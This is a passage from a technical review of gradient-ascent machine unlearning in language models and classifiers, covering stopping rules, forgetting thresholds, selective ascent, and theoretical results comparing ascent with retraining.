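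Running ascent on text that a model hasn't memorised is also riskier. The push on a memorised token starts out weak, but if the model gives a word in an unmemorised novel a probability of 0.2, the push on it is 0.8 from the first update. Much of that push lowers the probability of ordinary English that appears in the book. Ascent on these books may therefore have been closer to untraining the model's English than to removing a memory of the text.

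Differences between the models are harder to assess. Larger models generally tolerated ascent better in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, so Llama and Mistral should have done well if only size mattered. But the GPT-Neo models had less accuracy to lose. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 21.9% on MathQA, which has five options per question, and 54.9% on Winogrande, which has two, so both scores were already close to chance. Jang and colleagues also judged the effects of successive requests by average accuracy, which had hidden damage to dialogue and perplexity in their other runs.

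Neither experiment changed one of these factors while holding the others constant. Rerunning ascent on the ten books, but stopping at a forgetting threshold instead of after a full pass, would show how much of the damage came from the stopping rule.

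## Deciding when to stop

In ordinary training, developers can track the loss on held-out text and stop when it no longer falls. Gradient ascent has no such signal, because the loss on the forget set keeps rising past the level it would have in a model retrained without that data. When Yin and colleagues ran gradient ascent, model utility had fallen to 0.000 by the checkpoint they evaluated. Developers therefore need a stopping rule based on something other than the forget-set loss.

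### A fixed number of passes

The simplest rule is to fix the length of the run in advance, which requires no extra data and no testing during the run. In the original TOFU experiments, Maini and colleagues ran each method for five passes through the forget set. Zhou and colleagues say the usual way to prevent collapse is to limit the run to a few passes, and add that ascent often works on smaller datasets.

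The same number of passes over the forget set means about ten times as many updates on TOFU's 10% task as on the 1% task. Five passes happen to end near the peak in forget quality that Zhang and colleagues saw on the 1% task, but five may not be a good choice for the larger tasks.

Setting a fixed number of updates instead doesn't solve the problem, because some texts take longer to forget than others. When Jang and colleagues made the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo forget a single passage, it took 4 to 10 updates, depending on the passage. The smallest model took 5 to 14. Even among the court opinions in their comparison of text sources, ten updates were enough for two of the five groups but not the other three.

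### A threshold based on unseen text

The forgetting threshold that Jang and colleagues used in their main experiments combines two measures. One is extraction likelihood, the overlap between a passage and the model's continuations of its openings. For a passage $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\mathrm{OVERLAP}_n\big(f(x_{<t}),\; x_{\ge t}\big)$$

Here $f(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation of the tokens before position $t$, and $x_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the original passage. $\mathrm{OVERLAP}_n$ is the share of $n$-token stretches in the continuation that also occur in $x_{\ge t}$. The experiments used $n = 10$. A 50-token continuation contains 41 such stretches. If it copies 20 tokens in a row, 11 of those stretches match, so the overlap is 27%.

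Memorisation accuracy tests one token at a time and always gives the model the correct preceding text:

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\Big\}$$

The sum counts the positions where the model's most likely next token is the right one. Memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood can differ widely. A model that gets every tenth token wrong has a memorisation accuracy of about 90%, but it will rarely copy ten tokens in a row, so its extraction likelihood is close to 0.

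Jang and colleagues set the thresholds by averaging each measure over 10,000 passages from the part of the Pile held back from training. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, this gave 5.53% for extraction likelihood and 34.02% for memorisation accuracy. A passage counts as forgotten when both its scores are at or below the thresholds. For a group of passages, they compared the group's average scores with the same thresholds.

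The rule needs some unseen text but no retain set or retrained model. But extraction likelihood is slow to measure. A 200-token passage has 190 openings, so checking 32 such passages can require the model to generate about 640,000 tokens, while a single update on them processes only 6,400.

Another, less strict rule stopped unlearning once the model reproduced the passages less than an OPT model of the same size did. The OPT models had been trained on a version of the Pile with duplicate text removed, which reduces memorisation. The table compares the two stopping points for 32 passages.

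| Model | Stopping rule | Updates | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | Below OPT | 11.0 | 3.7% | 50.1% | 42.6% | 8.0 |
| 125M | Unseen text | 17.2 | 1.0% | 27.4% | 39.9% | 2.6 |
| 1.3B | Below OPT | 8.0 | 11.0% | 62.2% | 49.7% | 11.6 |
| 1.3B | Unseen text | 13.8 | 1.9% | 30.4% | 49.7% | 8.5 |
| 2.7B | Below OPT | 5.4 | 13.0% | 66.0% | 52.3% | 12.5 |
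| 2.7B | Unseen text | 10.8 | 1.6% | 31.0% | 51.9% | 11.1 |

Most of the damage came after the earlier stopping point. The smallest model's dialogue score fell by 1.4 points over the first 11 updates and by 5.4 over the next six. The two larger models' dialogue scores had not dropped at the earlier point, but these models could still predict more than 60% of the tokens in the passages, so stopping there would be hard to defend to someone who had asked for deletion.

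The stricter runs usually seem to have ended when memorisation accuracy fell below its threshold. It finished only a few points below, whereas extraction likelihood finished far below its own threshold. The smallest model had already met its extraction threshold of 4.99% after 11 updates, so the updates that ruined its dialogue were needed only to lower memorisation accuracy.

A model can meet both thresholds and still reveal a secret. Suppose a passage of 200 tokens contains a phone number of ten tokens, and the model completes the number only when prompted with an opening that ends just before it. That is one opening out of 190, so it adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the extraction likelihood. A memorisation accuracy of 30% allows about 60 correct tokens, which can include all ten in the number. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may be more complicated than trying openings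 of different lengths.

They also note that the threshold depends on which unseen text they average over. Their sample had the same mix of sources as the whole Pile, but the passages to forget came from a set chosen for being easy to extract. Some of these passages, such as software licences, probably appear in many other documents. A retrained model would still recite a common licence, so lowering memorisation accuracy on that licence to 34% would remove too much. For a list of random serial numbers, accuracy might need to fall below 34%.

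Overshooting can also be extreme when the forget set is a single passage. In one such run, the largest model ended with a memorisation accuracy of 3.0%, although it had not met both conditions one update earlier.

### Stopping when other abilities suffer

A developer can also keep testing the model on things it should still know and stop training when the score drops too far. This limits the damage, but the developer needs suitable test data and must decide how large a drop to accept. The score also doesn't show whether the model has forgotten what it was supposed to forget.

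The choice of test affects when unlearning stops. A rule based on benchmark accuracy would not have stopped unlearning in the 1.3-billion-parameter model between the two points in the table above, even though the model's dialogue score was falling.

Using the retrained model's score as the limit avoids an arbitrary choice. Lee and colleagues used such a rule for MUSE. After each pass through the forget set, they compared the unlearned model with the retrained one on questions about the retain set. The run was to stop at the first pass where the unlearned model scored lower, or after ten passes if that never happened.

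For gradient ascent alone, the rule stopped training after the first pass on both the news articles and the *Harry Potter* novels. By then the model already scored 0 on the retain-set questions. One pass through the news articles takes about 12 updates, or about 50 seconds at the speed Lee and colleagues measured, assuming the same batch size and text length as in their timing tests. Testing after every update and keeping the last acceptable checkpoint would have given a better chance of ending with a usable model, though that model might not have forgotten much.

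The rule also works poorly when the original model is barely better than the retrained one, or worse. On the news articles, the original model scored 55.2 and the retrained one 55.0, so almost any damage would end the run. On the novels, the original model scored 66.9 and the retrained one 74.5, so the stopping condition held before unlearning began.

The reported results are hard to reconcile with the rule as described, so Lee and colleagues may have applied a somewhat different one. They list pass 5 as the stopping point for ascent with a KL retain loss on the novels. To get that far under the described rule, the model would have had to score at least 74.5 after each of the first four passes, well above where it started, and then drop to the reported 37.2. On the news articles, the same method ran for all ten passes and ended at 44.8. The score would have had to stay at 55.0 or higher through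 the ninth pass and then fall by more than ten points in the tenth.

To decide when to stop, MUSE uses only the retrained model's score on the retain set. A rule could instead stop ascent when the model's score on the forget set matches the retrained model's, which is closer to the goal of unlearning. Both rules require a retrained model, and a developer who has one can use it instead of the unlearned one. Such rules are therefore practical only in benchmarks, where retraining takes little compute.

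### A separate limit for each passage

An average can meet a threshold even when many individual passages do not. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, ran ascent on 32 passages until their average memorisation accuracy was at most 33%, roughly the threshold for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. The model still largely remembered five passages, which scored above 60%, and had forgotten eight others far more thoroughly than necessary, with scores below 10%.

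Their alternative, selective gradient ascent, updates the model only on the passages that need it:

1. Run ascent on the passages with a memorisation accuracy above 70%.
2. After each pass, measure all the passages again and update the list.
3. When no passage is above 70%, run ascent on whichever passage currently has the highest score.
4. Stop when the average reaches the threshold for unseen text.

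Passages can share phrases, so forgetting one may change the scores of others, and the best order for unlearning them is hard to know in advance. Measuring the scores again after each pass avoids having to choose an order, although unlearning the passages one after another in a fixed order would be simpler.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou compared the two methods on five sets of 32 passages. They counted a passage as an outlier if its final memorisation accuracy was at most 15% or at least 60%.

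| Model | Outliers, ordinary | Outliers, selective | Dialogue F1, ordinary | Dialogue F1, selective | Benchmark accuracy, ordinary | Benchmark accuracy, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| 1.3B | 9.4 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| 2.7B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.0% | 55.2% |

The selective method left far fewer outliers and took 25% to 50% longer to run. Its effect on general ability was mixed. Dialogue scores were higher in all three models, but benchmark accuracy was lower in two of them. With 8 or 16 passages, the smallest model's dialogue score was worse than after ordinary ascent. Updating on one passage at a time may be part of the reason, since Jang and colleagues found that small batches damage general ability.

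The low outliers matter because excessive forgetting can reveal that a passage was in the training data. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou compared the model's loss on a text with its average loss on slightly reworded copies. A large difference in either direction suggests that the model trained on the original. They tested this on 128 emails the model had unlearned and 128 chat dialogues that served as unseen text. The attack was 50% more successful after unlearning than before. Emails and chat dialogues differ in other ways, which could make them easier to tell apart. They describe such passages as "extractable", but the attack only detects that a text was in the training data and doesn't recover its wording.

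Selective ascent cannot repair a passage that has already fallen too low. It also applies the same 70% limit to every passage, whether a common licence or a private letter.

### Choosing the stopping point in hindsight

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the success of ascent depends on its settings. It used image classifiers, which are small enough to train hundreds of times. The main experiments used ResNet-9, a small neural network, and CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 training images in ten classes.

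They compared the unlearned models with retrained ones using a score from Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, called the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. A classifier's margin on an image is how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. Training involves some randomness, so 100 retrained models give a spread of margins on the same image, and 100 unlearned models give another. KLoM is the KL divergence between these two distributions, and 0 means a perfect match. If both are bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the score is

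$$\mathrm{KLoM} = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A gap of one standard deviation between the averages gives a KLoM score of 0.5, and a gap of four gives 8. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues calculated KLoM for each image and reported the 95th percentile, so a method that handled a tenth of the images badly would score poorly even if it handled the rest well. They needed more than 80 models for the distributions to become stable.

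The nine forget sets contained 10, 100 or 500 images. Three were selected at random, and the other six consisted of images with an especially strong, related influence on the classifier's predictions. Ascent was run on each set with seven learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.05, and 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 passes, for a total of 35 combinations per set, each with 100 models.

Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. On the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning, so a better stopping rule would not have helped. Larger forget sets were also harder to unlearn. Alternating ascent with ordinary training on the retain set succeeded in some runs on one influential set, but unlearning 0.2% of the data took about 25% of the computation needed to retrain.

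When there were only ten random images to forget, some runs of ascent alone seemed to work. They came close to the retrained models on the forgotten images without doing much damage to predictions on other images. But these runs needed the right learning rate and stopping time, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues could identify them only by comparing every run with the retrained models. They call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion".

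Gradient ascent raises the loss on each example, but the developer doesn't know what loss a model retrained without the data would have, and that target differs between examples. Suppose a retrained model would predict 80% of the tokens in a common licence and 20% of those in a private email, and the original model predicts 95% of both. If ascent lowers both accuracies at the same rate, the email is still 60 points too high when the licence reaches its target. When the email reaches 20%, the licence is 60 points too low. Stopping halfway between these points leaves each of them 30 points off. Real examples also change at different speeds, so even a developer who knew every target might not find one good time to stop.

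Georgiev and colleagues avoid this problem by first estimating what retrained models would output and then training the existing model to match those outputs. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that the method unlearns well but question whether it can scale once all the computation it requires is counted.

Reporting each method at its best checkpoint can overstate how well ascent works, because no one could identify that checkpoint without a retrained model for comparison. Trying more learning rates and stopping times makes it more likely that one checkpoint will come close to the retrained model. A method that levels off benefits less from this search because its neighbouring checkpoints are similar. Always reporting the last checkpoint can be unfair to ascent, which may have performed much better a few updates earlier.

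Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend choosing the selection rule before deployment, or at least without using the final score. For instance, a researcher could tune the settings on some forget sets and test them on others. But the forget sets in their study varied so much in difficulty that good settings for one may not suit another. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also report every run rather than only the best.

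They also recommend measuring how far the original model is from the retrained ones before unlearning begins. Many images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are near-duplicates, so removing some of them changes little. With a tenth of MNIST as the forget set, the original model had a KLoM of 1.79 on those images and 1.71 on images that neither it nor the retrained models had trained on, so any method that hardly changed the model would have seemed to succeed.

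All the KLoM evidence comes from image classifiers, which choose among a few classes rather than write text, so language models may have more or fewer usable stopping points. The brief peak in forget quality on TOFU's 1% task suggests that timing matters for them too. Jang and colleagues' forgetting threshold is less prone to hindsight because they calculated it from unseen text, without looking at a retrained model. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell how close their model was to a retrained one when unlearning stopped.

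## Whether ascent can reproduce a retrained model

Three theoretical results about gradient ascent, all for small classifiers with two labels, reach different conclusions. In one, a single step can nearly reproduce a retrained model. In another, every step can move the model further from the retrained one. In the third, ascent can reach the right balance of features but take almost as long as retraining. All three can be true because they make different assumptions about the data and the number of steps.

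### One step of the right size

The positive result comes from Melamed and colleagues. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which scores an input $x$ as logistic regression does. It predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The margin is the score times the correct label $y$, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

They build on earlier proofs that long training on data a classifier can fit turns its weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This solution has the form

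$$w = \sum_i a_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

where $a_i$ is the size of example $i$'s contribution. A model's weights are not usually a sum of separate contributions from its training examples, but here they are. The solution meets four conditions:

- No contribution is negative.
- The weights equal the sum of the contributions.
- Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 contribute.
- Every margin is at least 1.

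To delete example $l$, ascent has to subtract $a_l y_l x_l$. With the logistic loss, an ascent step of size $\beta$ changes the weights by $-\beta(1-p)\,y_l x_l$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. The right step size is therefore

$$\beta = \frac{a_l}{1-p}$$

The factor $1-p$ is the same push that makes ordinary ascent start slowly on memorised text. Dividing by it cancels the slow start.

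A second step of the same size would do a lot of damage. Suppose the example has length 1, doesn't overlap with any other example, and contributes 1. Its margin is 1, so $p$ is 0.73 and the right step size is 3.72. One step reduces its contribution to 0 and $p$ to 0.5, a pure guess. The push is now stronger, so another step takes the contribution to −1.86 and $p$ to 0.13, as if the classifier had been trained on the example with the wrong label.

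A finite training run satisfies the four conditions only approximately, so the success criterion allows small errors. The weights may differ from the sum of contributions by up to $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ limits how far a contributing example's margin may exceed 1. Unlearning succeeds if, whichever example it deletes, the new weights point in nearly the same direction as some weights that meet these relaxed conditions for the remaining examples. The cosine similarity between the two must be at least $1-\tau$, where 1 is a perfect match. The criterion compares only directions because doubling all the weights doesn't change any label.

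Cosine similarity to the retrained model can be misleading, because the original model may already score well. With 1,000 examples of equal length and no overlap, the original model scores 0.9995. The error $\epsilon$ is more informative because, measured against the remaining examples, it is about 1 for the original model, and the ascent step returns it to roughly its value before deletion.

A linear classifier has only one max-margin solution, so meeting the criterion closely means coming close to the retrained model. Melamed and colleagues also prove a version for two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Removing a contribution can switch some of these units on or off, so the proof compares the result with a slightly corrected network in which the units keep their original state. A retrained two-layer network must approximately meet the conditions,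 but many different networks can meet them, so one that meets them need not resemble the retrained network.

To delete several examples, they add up the ascent steps in a single update, with a separate step size for each example. Ordinary ascent uses one learning rate for all the examples, which would be about right here because their margins are similar. But if two examples made equal contributions and the model gave one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.5, the first would need a step size 50 times as large.

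### How much overlap the theorem allows

This theorem requires nearly orthogonal examples, as does the one by Zhang and colleagues on how fast ascent moves a model. For a linear classifier with examples of length about 1, the overlap between any two must be below 0.0025 if there are 10 examples, and below 0.000025 if there are 1,000.

The limit for two-layer networks is stricter still, and the paper's experiment doesn't meet it. The experiment used 10 random examples of 1,000 numbers each and networks with 400 hidden units. The theorem would allow an overlap of about 0.0000006, but such examples typically overlap by about 0.03. Even so, the calculated step size worked well, and much larger or smaller steps gave worse results. The real limit may therefore be looser than the proof requires, although 10 examples is a very small test.

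A case with three examples, A, B and C, shows why overlap matters. All three have length 1 and the same label. B overlaps with A, and C overlaps with neither. Ascent deletes A with the step size from the theorem.

| Overlap between A and B | Similarity to retrained model before the step | Similarity after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.816 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.842 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.981 |
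| 0.9 | 0.987 | 0.955 |

When A and B are similar, each contributes about half of what the classifier needs to label them both. Retraining without A would raise B's contribution to 1. The ascent step removes A's contribution but leaves B's at 0.53 when their overlap is 0.9. Above an overlap of about 0.75, the step moves the classifier further from the retrained model.

Some overlap between training examples can help predictions on new data. Melamed and colleagues consider two clusters of examples, one for each label, where members of the same cluster overlap slightly. Each training example makes the classifier a little more likely to label the rest of its cluster correctly, so new predictions remain accurate after a deletion. For the same reason, the classifier should still label the deleted example correctly, as a retrained one would.

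### Forget sets that resemble the rest of the data

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a general version of this last point for forget sets chosen at random. A retrained model has never seen the forget set, so a random forget set is just like test data to it. If the set has $n$ examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its test accuracy by at least $g$ is at most

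$$2e^{-2ng^2}$$

For 500 examples, the chance of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is below one in 10,000. For 100 examples, it is at most 27%. For 10 examples, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is too loose to be useful.

They conclude that ascent can't unlearn a random set without damaging the model. The lemma doesn't prove this, because it describes only the retrained model. If a classifier labels all its training images correctly but only 93% of new ones, unlearning should lower its accuracy on a random forget set to about 93%. Ascent helps until accuracy reaches that level and does harm afterwards. The forgetting threshold that Jang and colleagues calculated from unseen text follows the same logic.

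The lemma doesn't apply when the forget set differs from the rest of the data. For example, when Golatkar and colleagues made a network forget every photograph of one person, the right target was zero accuracy on those photographs. The lemma also assumes independent examples. The 400 questions in TOFU's largest task concern only 20 authors, so they provide less evidence than 400 unrelated questions would.

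### When every step goes the wrong way

A stronger objection from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues concerns ascent with a retain loss. They study a linear classifier with the loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$ and a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small by adding $\frac{\rho}{2}w^2$ for each weight $w$. The examples fall into groups, each depending on its own weight. All the examples in a group affect that weight identically, so they overlap completely.

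The retain set has $R$ examples and the forget set has $F$. Of these, $r$ and $f$ depend on a particular weight. Training on all the data minimises

$$\frac{r+f}{R+F}\,e^{-w} + \frac{\rho}{2}w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w e^w = \frac{r+f}{\rho(R+F)}$. The Lambert function $W(z)$ is the solution of $we^w = z$, so the weights under the three procedures are

$$w_{\text{trained}} = W\!\left(\frac{r+f}{\rho(R+F)}\right), \qquad w_{\text{retrained}} = W\!\left(\frac{r}{\rho R}\right), \qquad w_{\text{ascent}} = W\!\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{r}{R}-\frac{f}{F}\right)\right)$$

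The last formula gives the point where ascent with a retain loss would settle. The table uses 90 retained and 10 forgotten examples and a ridge penalty of 0.1. In every row, 20 of the retained examples depend on the weight.

| Forgotten examples that depend on the weight | Trained | Retrained | Ascent with retain loss heads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.853 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.902 | 0.643 |
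| 2 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.902 | no limit |

With one such example, the inputs to the Lambert function are 2.1 for the original model, 2.22 for the retrained model and 1.22 for the limit of ascent with a retain loss. The corresponding weights are 0.875, 0.902 and 0.643 (as a check, $0.875 \times e^{0.875}$ is 2.10). Retraining therefore raises the weight, but ascent lowers it. The weight would end up almost ten times as far from the retrained value as it started, and because every ascent step moves it further away, stopping early can only reduce the harm.

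With three such examples, the weight should fall slightly, and ascent does lower it at first. But the weight passes 0.902 and keeps falling forever, because the forget set now outweighs the retain set on this weight. A good stopping time exists for this weight but not for the one above, and a single classifier can contain both weights.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that ascent with a retain loss goes the wrong way whenever

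$$\frac{F^2}{R(R+2F)} \;\le\; \frac{f}{r} \;\le\; \frac{F}{R}$$

Here the range is 0.010 to 0.111, which covers the rows with one and two forgotten examples. At the upper limit, the feature is equally common in both sets, so deletion should change nothing. Ascent with a retain loss instead drives the weight to 0 because the two sets cancel out.

Ascent moves the weight in the wrong direction here because the training objective averages the loss over the examples, which is a common convention. After deletion, each remaining example counts for 1/90 of the loss instead of 1/100, while the ridge penalty stays at 0.1, so the retrained weight rises. If each remaining example still counted for 1/100, the retrained weight would be 0.853. Ascent would pass it on the way down from 0.875, so not every step would be harmful.

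Descent on the retain set alone would reach 0.902 in this problem, so only the ascent term moves the weight away from the right answer. When the groups overlap only partly, there is no exact solution, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found numerically that ascent with a retain loss was harmful in a range of cases, and that the range widened as the forget set grew.

They also show that later training on the retain set can't always repair the damage. Their example has 14 points on a line and a small classifier that can't label all of them correctly:

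| Position | Label | Points | Points to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 |

The original classifier misclassifies only the single point at 3. Retraining without the two forgotten points gives the same error, with 11 of the remaining 12 points correct. But under ascent with a retain loss, the two forgotten points at 4 cancel the two retained points there. The best solution then labels the point at 3 correctly and ignores position 4, which leaves two retained points wrong. This solution is a local minimum of the retraining loss, so small training steps on the retain set won't move the classifier away from it.

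A smaller ascent step would avoid this particular outcome, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that changing the number of forgotten points can recreate the problem at any ratio of step sizes. They acknowledge that their models are simple and that their proofs don't rule out a more complex model or method that avoids it.

### The correction that retraining makes

A formula for the difference between the trained and retrained weights helps explain why one ascent step can work while many fail. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, derive it from the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum of a loss. Let $L_R$ and $L_F$ be the total losses on the retain and forget sets, $\hat\theta$ the trained weights and $\theta_r$ the retrained ones. Then

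$$\nabla L_R(\hat\theta) + \nabla L_F(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \nabla L_R(\theta_r) = 0$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $\nabla L_R(\theta_r) - \nabla L_R(\hat\theta) = \nabla L_F(\hat\theta)$. If the curvature $H$ of the retain loss stays roughly constant between the two sets of weights, it follows that

$$\theta_r \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\hat\theta)$$

The correction is an ascent step on the forget set that uses the forget-set gradient only at the trained weights, whereas ordinary ascent takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The correction also divides the gradient by the curvature of the retain loss, so the weights move little in directions where a change would sharply increase that loss.

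Suppose the forget-set gradient is 1 in two directions, and the retain loss has a curvature of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The right correction is 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Ordinary ascent moves equally far in both, so a learning rate of 1 is 100 times too large for the first direction, and a rate of 0.01 is 100 times too small for the second.

Xie and colleagues turn the formula into an iterative algorithm that keeps the forget-set gradient fixed. At each step, it measures how much the gradient on a sample of retained data has changed, and it converges when that change matches the forget-set gradient. They note that ascent alone lacks this kind of convergence guarantee. Their theory assumes many more examples than weights, the reverse of what is usual for language models.

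The positive and negative results can both hold in the same dataset. In the example with 90 retained and 10 forgotten examples, suppose one weight is used by only one forgotten example. Training sets that weight to 0.091, and retraining would set it to 0. One ascent step of size 0.1 on that example's loss takes the weight exactly to 0, consistent with the formula for orthogonal data. Further steps make it negative and decrease it without limit, even with a retain loss. For the weight shared by one forgotten example and 20 retained ones, even the first step is wrong.

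### When deletion calls for a new feature

Subtracting an example's contribution may not be enough if a model retrained without that example would have learned something else in its place. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a case where deleting a tiny share of the data changes what the retrained model learns in this way.

Each input contains three numbers. The first is a shortcut of size $c$ that always matches the label. The other two carry an XOR feature, which depends on whether their signs agree. In the retain set, the label is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. The forget set reverses this rule.

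If the forget set is 1% of the data, the XOR numbers are ±0.1 in the retained examples and ±0.995 in the forgotten ones. Their products are ±0.01 and ±0.99, so each forgotten example counts 99 times as much on this feature. Because there are 99 times as many retained examples, the two groups cancel exactly, and a model trained on all the data doesn't learn the XOR feature. A model retrained without the forget set does learn it, and the feature eventually becomes far stronger than the shortcut. To reproduce the retrained model, unlearning therefore has to build a feature that the original model never had.

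Gradient ascent can reproduce a retrained model. In the forget set, the shortcut predicts the correct label and the XOR rule predicts the opposite one, so raising the loss weakens the shortcut and strengthens the XOR feature in the direction the retained data require. A common alternative, training on random labels for the forget set, fails to reproduce the retrained model even with extra training on the retain set. When 1% of the data must be forgotten, it leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the XOR feature.

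The difficulty is how long ascent takes. Dolgova and colleagues train the original and retrained models for equally long, then measure how long ascent needs to match the retrained model's balance between the two features. As training gets longer, the ratio of ascent time to retraining time approaches

$$\int_0^\infty \exp\!\left(-z-(1-q)\,u_0^2\,\sinh\!\left(\frac{2(1-q)}{c^2}z\right)\right)dz$$

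where $q$ is the share of data to forget and $u_0$ is the starting size of the weights for the XOR feature. With $q = 0.01$ and $c = 1$, the ratio is about 0.29 for $u_0 = 1$, 0.88 for $u_0 = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $u_0 = 0.01$. It is always below 1, but it gets as close to 1 as one likes when $u_0$ is small or the shortcut is strong.

Ascent is slow here because the original model is very confident. Late in training, the gradient is tiny, so the last small increases in the shortcut's weight take up most of the training time. Ascent starts with an equally tiny gradient and needs about as long to undo those increases. The step size from the first theorem, which divides by $1-p$, would remove much of this delay. AdamW probably would too, since the size of its updates largely doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

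Time in this theorem also differs from computation. It measures progress under very small steps, each using a whole dataset. When the forget set is 1% of the data, a step on it processes 1/99 as many examples as a step on the retain set. Ascent that takes 88% as many steps as retraining would then need about 0.9% of the computation.

The construction also relies on exact cancellation. With a slight imbalance, the original model would start to learn the XOR feature or its reverse. Ascent matches the right balance only briefly, because if it continues, it reduces the shortcut's weight to zero and then makes it negative.

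Experiments on image classifiers suggest that missing features are a problem outside this construction too. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 classes in a standard image dataset and compared eight unlearning methods. They did not test ascent alone, but they did test NegGrad+, which combines ascent with training on the retain set. Like the retrained model, the NegGrad+ model got none of the forgotten images right. They then froze each model's internal features and trained a new output layer to recognise flowers. The retrained model scored 90.3%, the original 89.7% and the NegGrad+ model 84.4%. By their measure, the NegGrad+ model also lacked more of the retrained model's features on the flower images than the original did.

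### How far this carries over to language models

None of these theorems covers a transformer. The max-margin result applies to models whose outputs scale in a fixed way when all their weights are multiplied by the same number, which isn't generally true of transformers. It also assumes that training continues until the model fits every example, whereas a large language model may see most of its training text only once or a few times.

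Linear classifiers also differ from language models in that they reach the same max-margin or ridge solution whatever order their training data come in. Yu and colleagues found that the order of training changed how much language models forgot under the same ascent procedure. The training data alone don't determine a language model's final weights, so no single correction can be right for every model trained on the same text.

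The effect of overlap between examples probably carries over best to language models. For a linear classifier trained on 400 examples, about as many as in TOFU's largest forget set, the first theorem would require overlaps below 0.00007, and answers about invented authors overlap far more than that. Common words such as "was" are like the weight shared with 20 retained examples. Retained text uses these words just as often, so retraining would hardly change how the model predicts them. A fact that appears only in the forget set is more like the weight used by only one example. This would explain why ascent can remove a fact and damage ordinary language in the same update.

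However, the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggested that the same weights produce both kinds of word, so separating the words isn't enough. No one has a practical way to calculate the right contribution or curvature for each of those weights.

It is less clear whether deletion often requires new features in language models. A model that memorised the answers to a set of mathematics problems might have learned a general method if the answers had not been in its training data. But most forget sets are tiny compared with the training data, and few are likely to offset the rest of the data as precisely as the one in the XOR construction does.

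The ridge example also shows a limit that no learning rate or stopping time can overcome. Ascent on the forget set lowers the forgotten example's weight whether or not 20 retained examples share it. Retraining would raise the weight by 0.027 if they share it and lower it by 0.091 if no other example does. The difference depends entirely on the retained data, which gradient ascent alone never uses.

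## Changes that limit the ascent

Most repairs to gradient ascent still lower the probability of the forget-set text. Some add a loss term that protects other text. Some shrink the gradient on tokens the model has already forgotten, and others replace the loss, which can rise without limit, with an objective the model can reach.

### Counterweights

The simplest repair combines ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, which researchers call gradient difference. It minimises

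$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. A KL penalty instead measures the change from the original model, $p_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

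Neither the retain loss nor the KL penalty changes the ascent term, which still lowers a forgotten token's logit by $1-p$ per step. Both act on other text, and they have little effect until the model's predictions on that text get worse. If a retained token has probability $q$, the retain loss raises its logit by $\lambda(1-q)$ per step, which is only $0.01\lambda$ when $q$ is 0.99. The KL penalty raises it by $\lambda(q_0-q)$, where $q_0$ is the token's original probability, so it has no effect until the model has changed.

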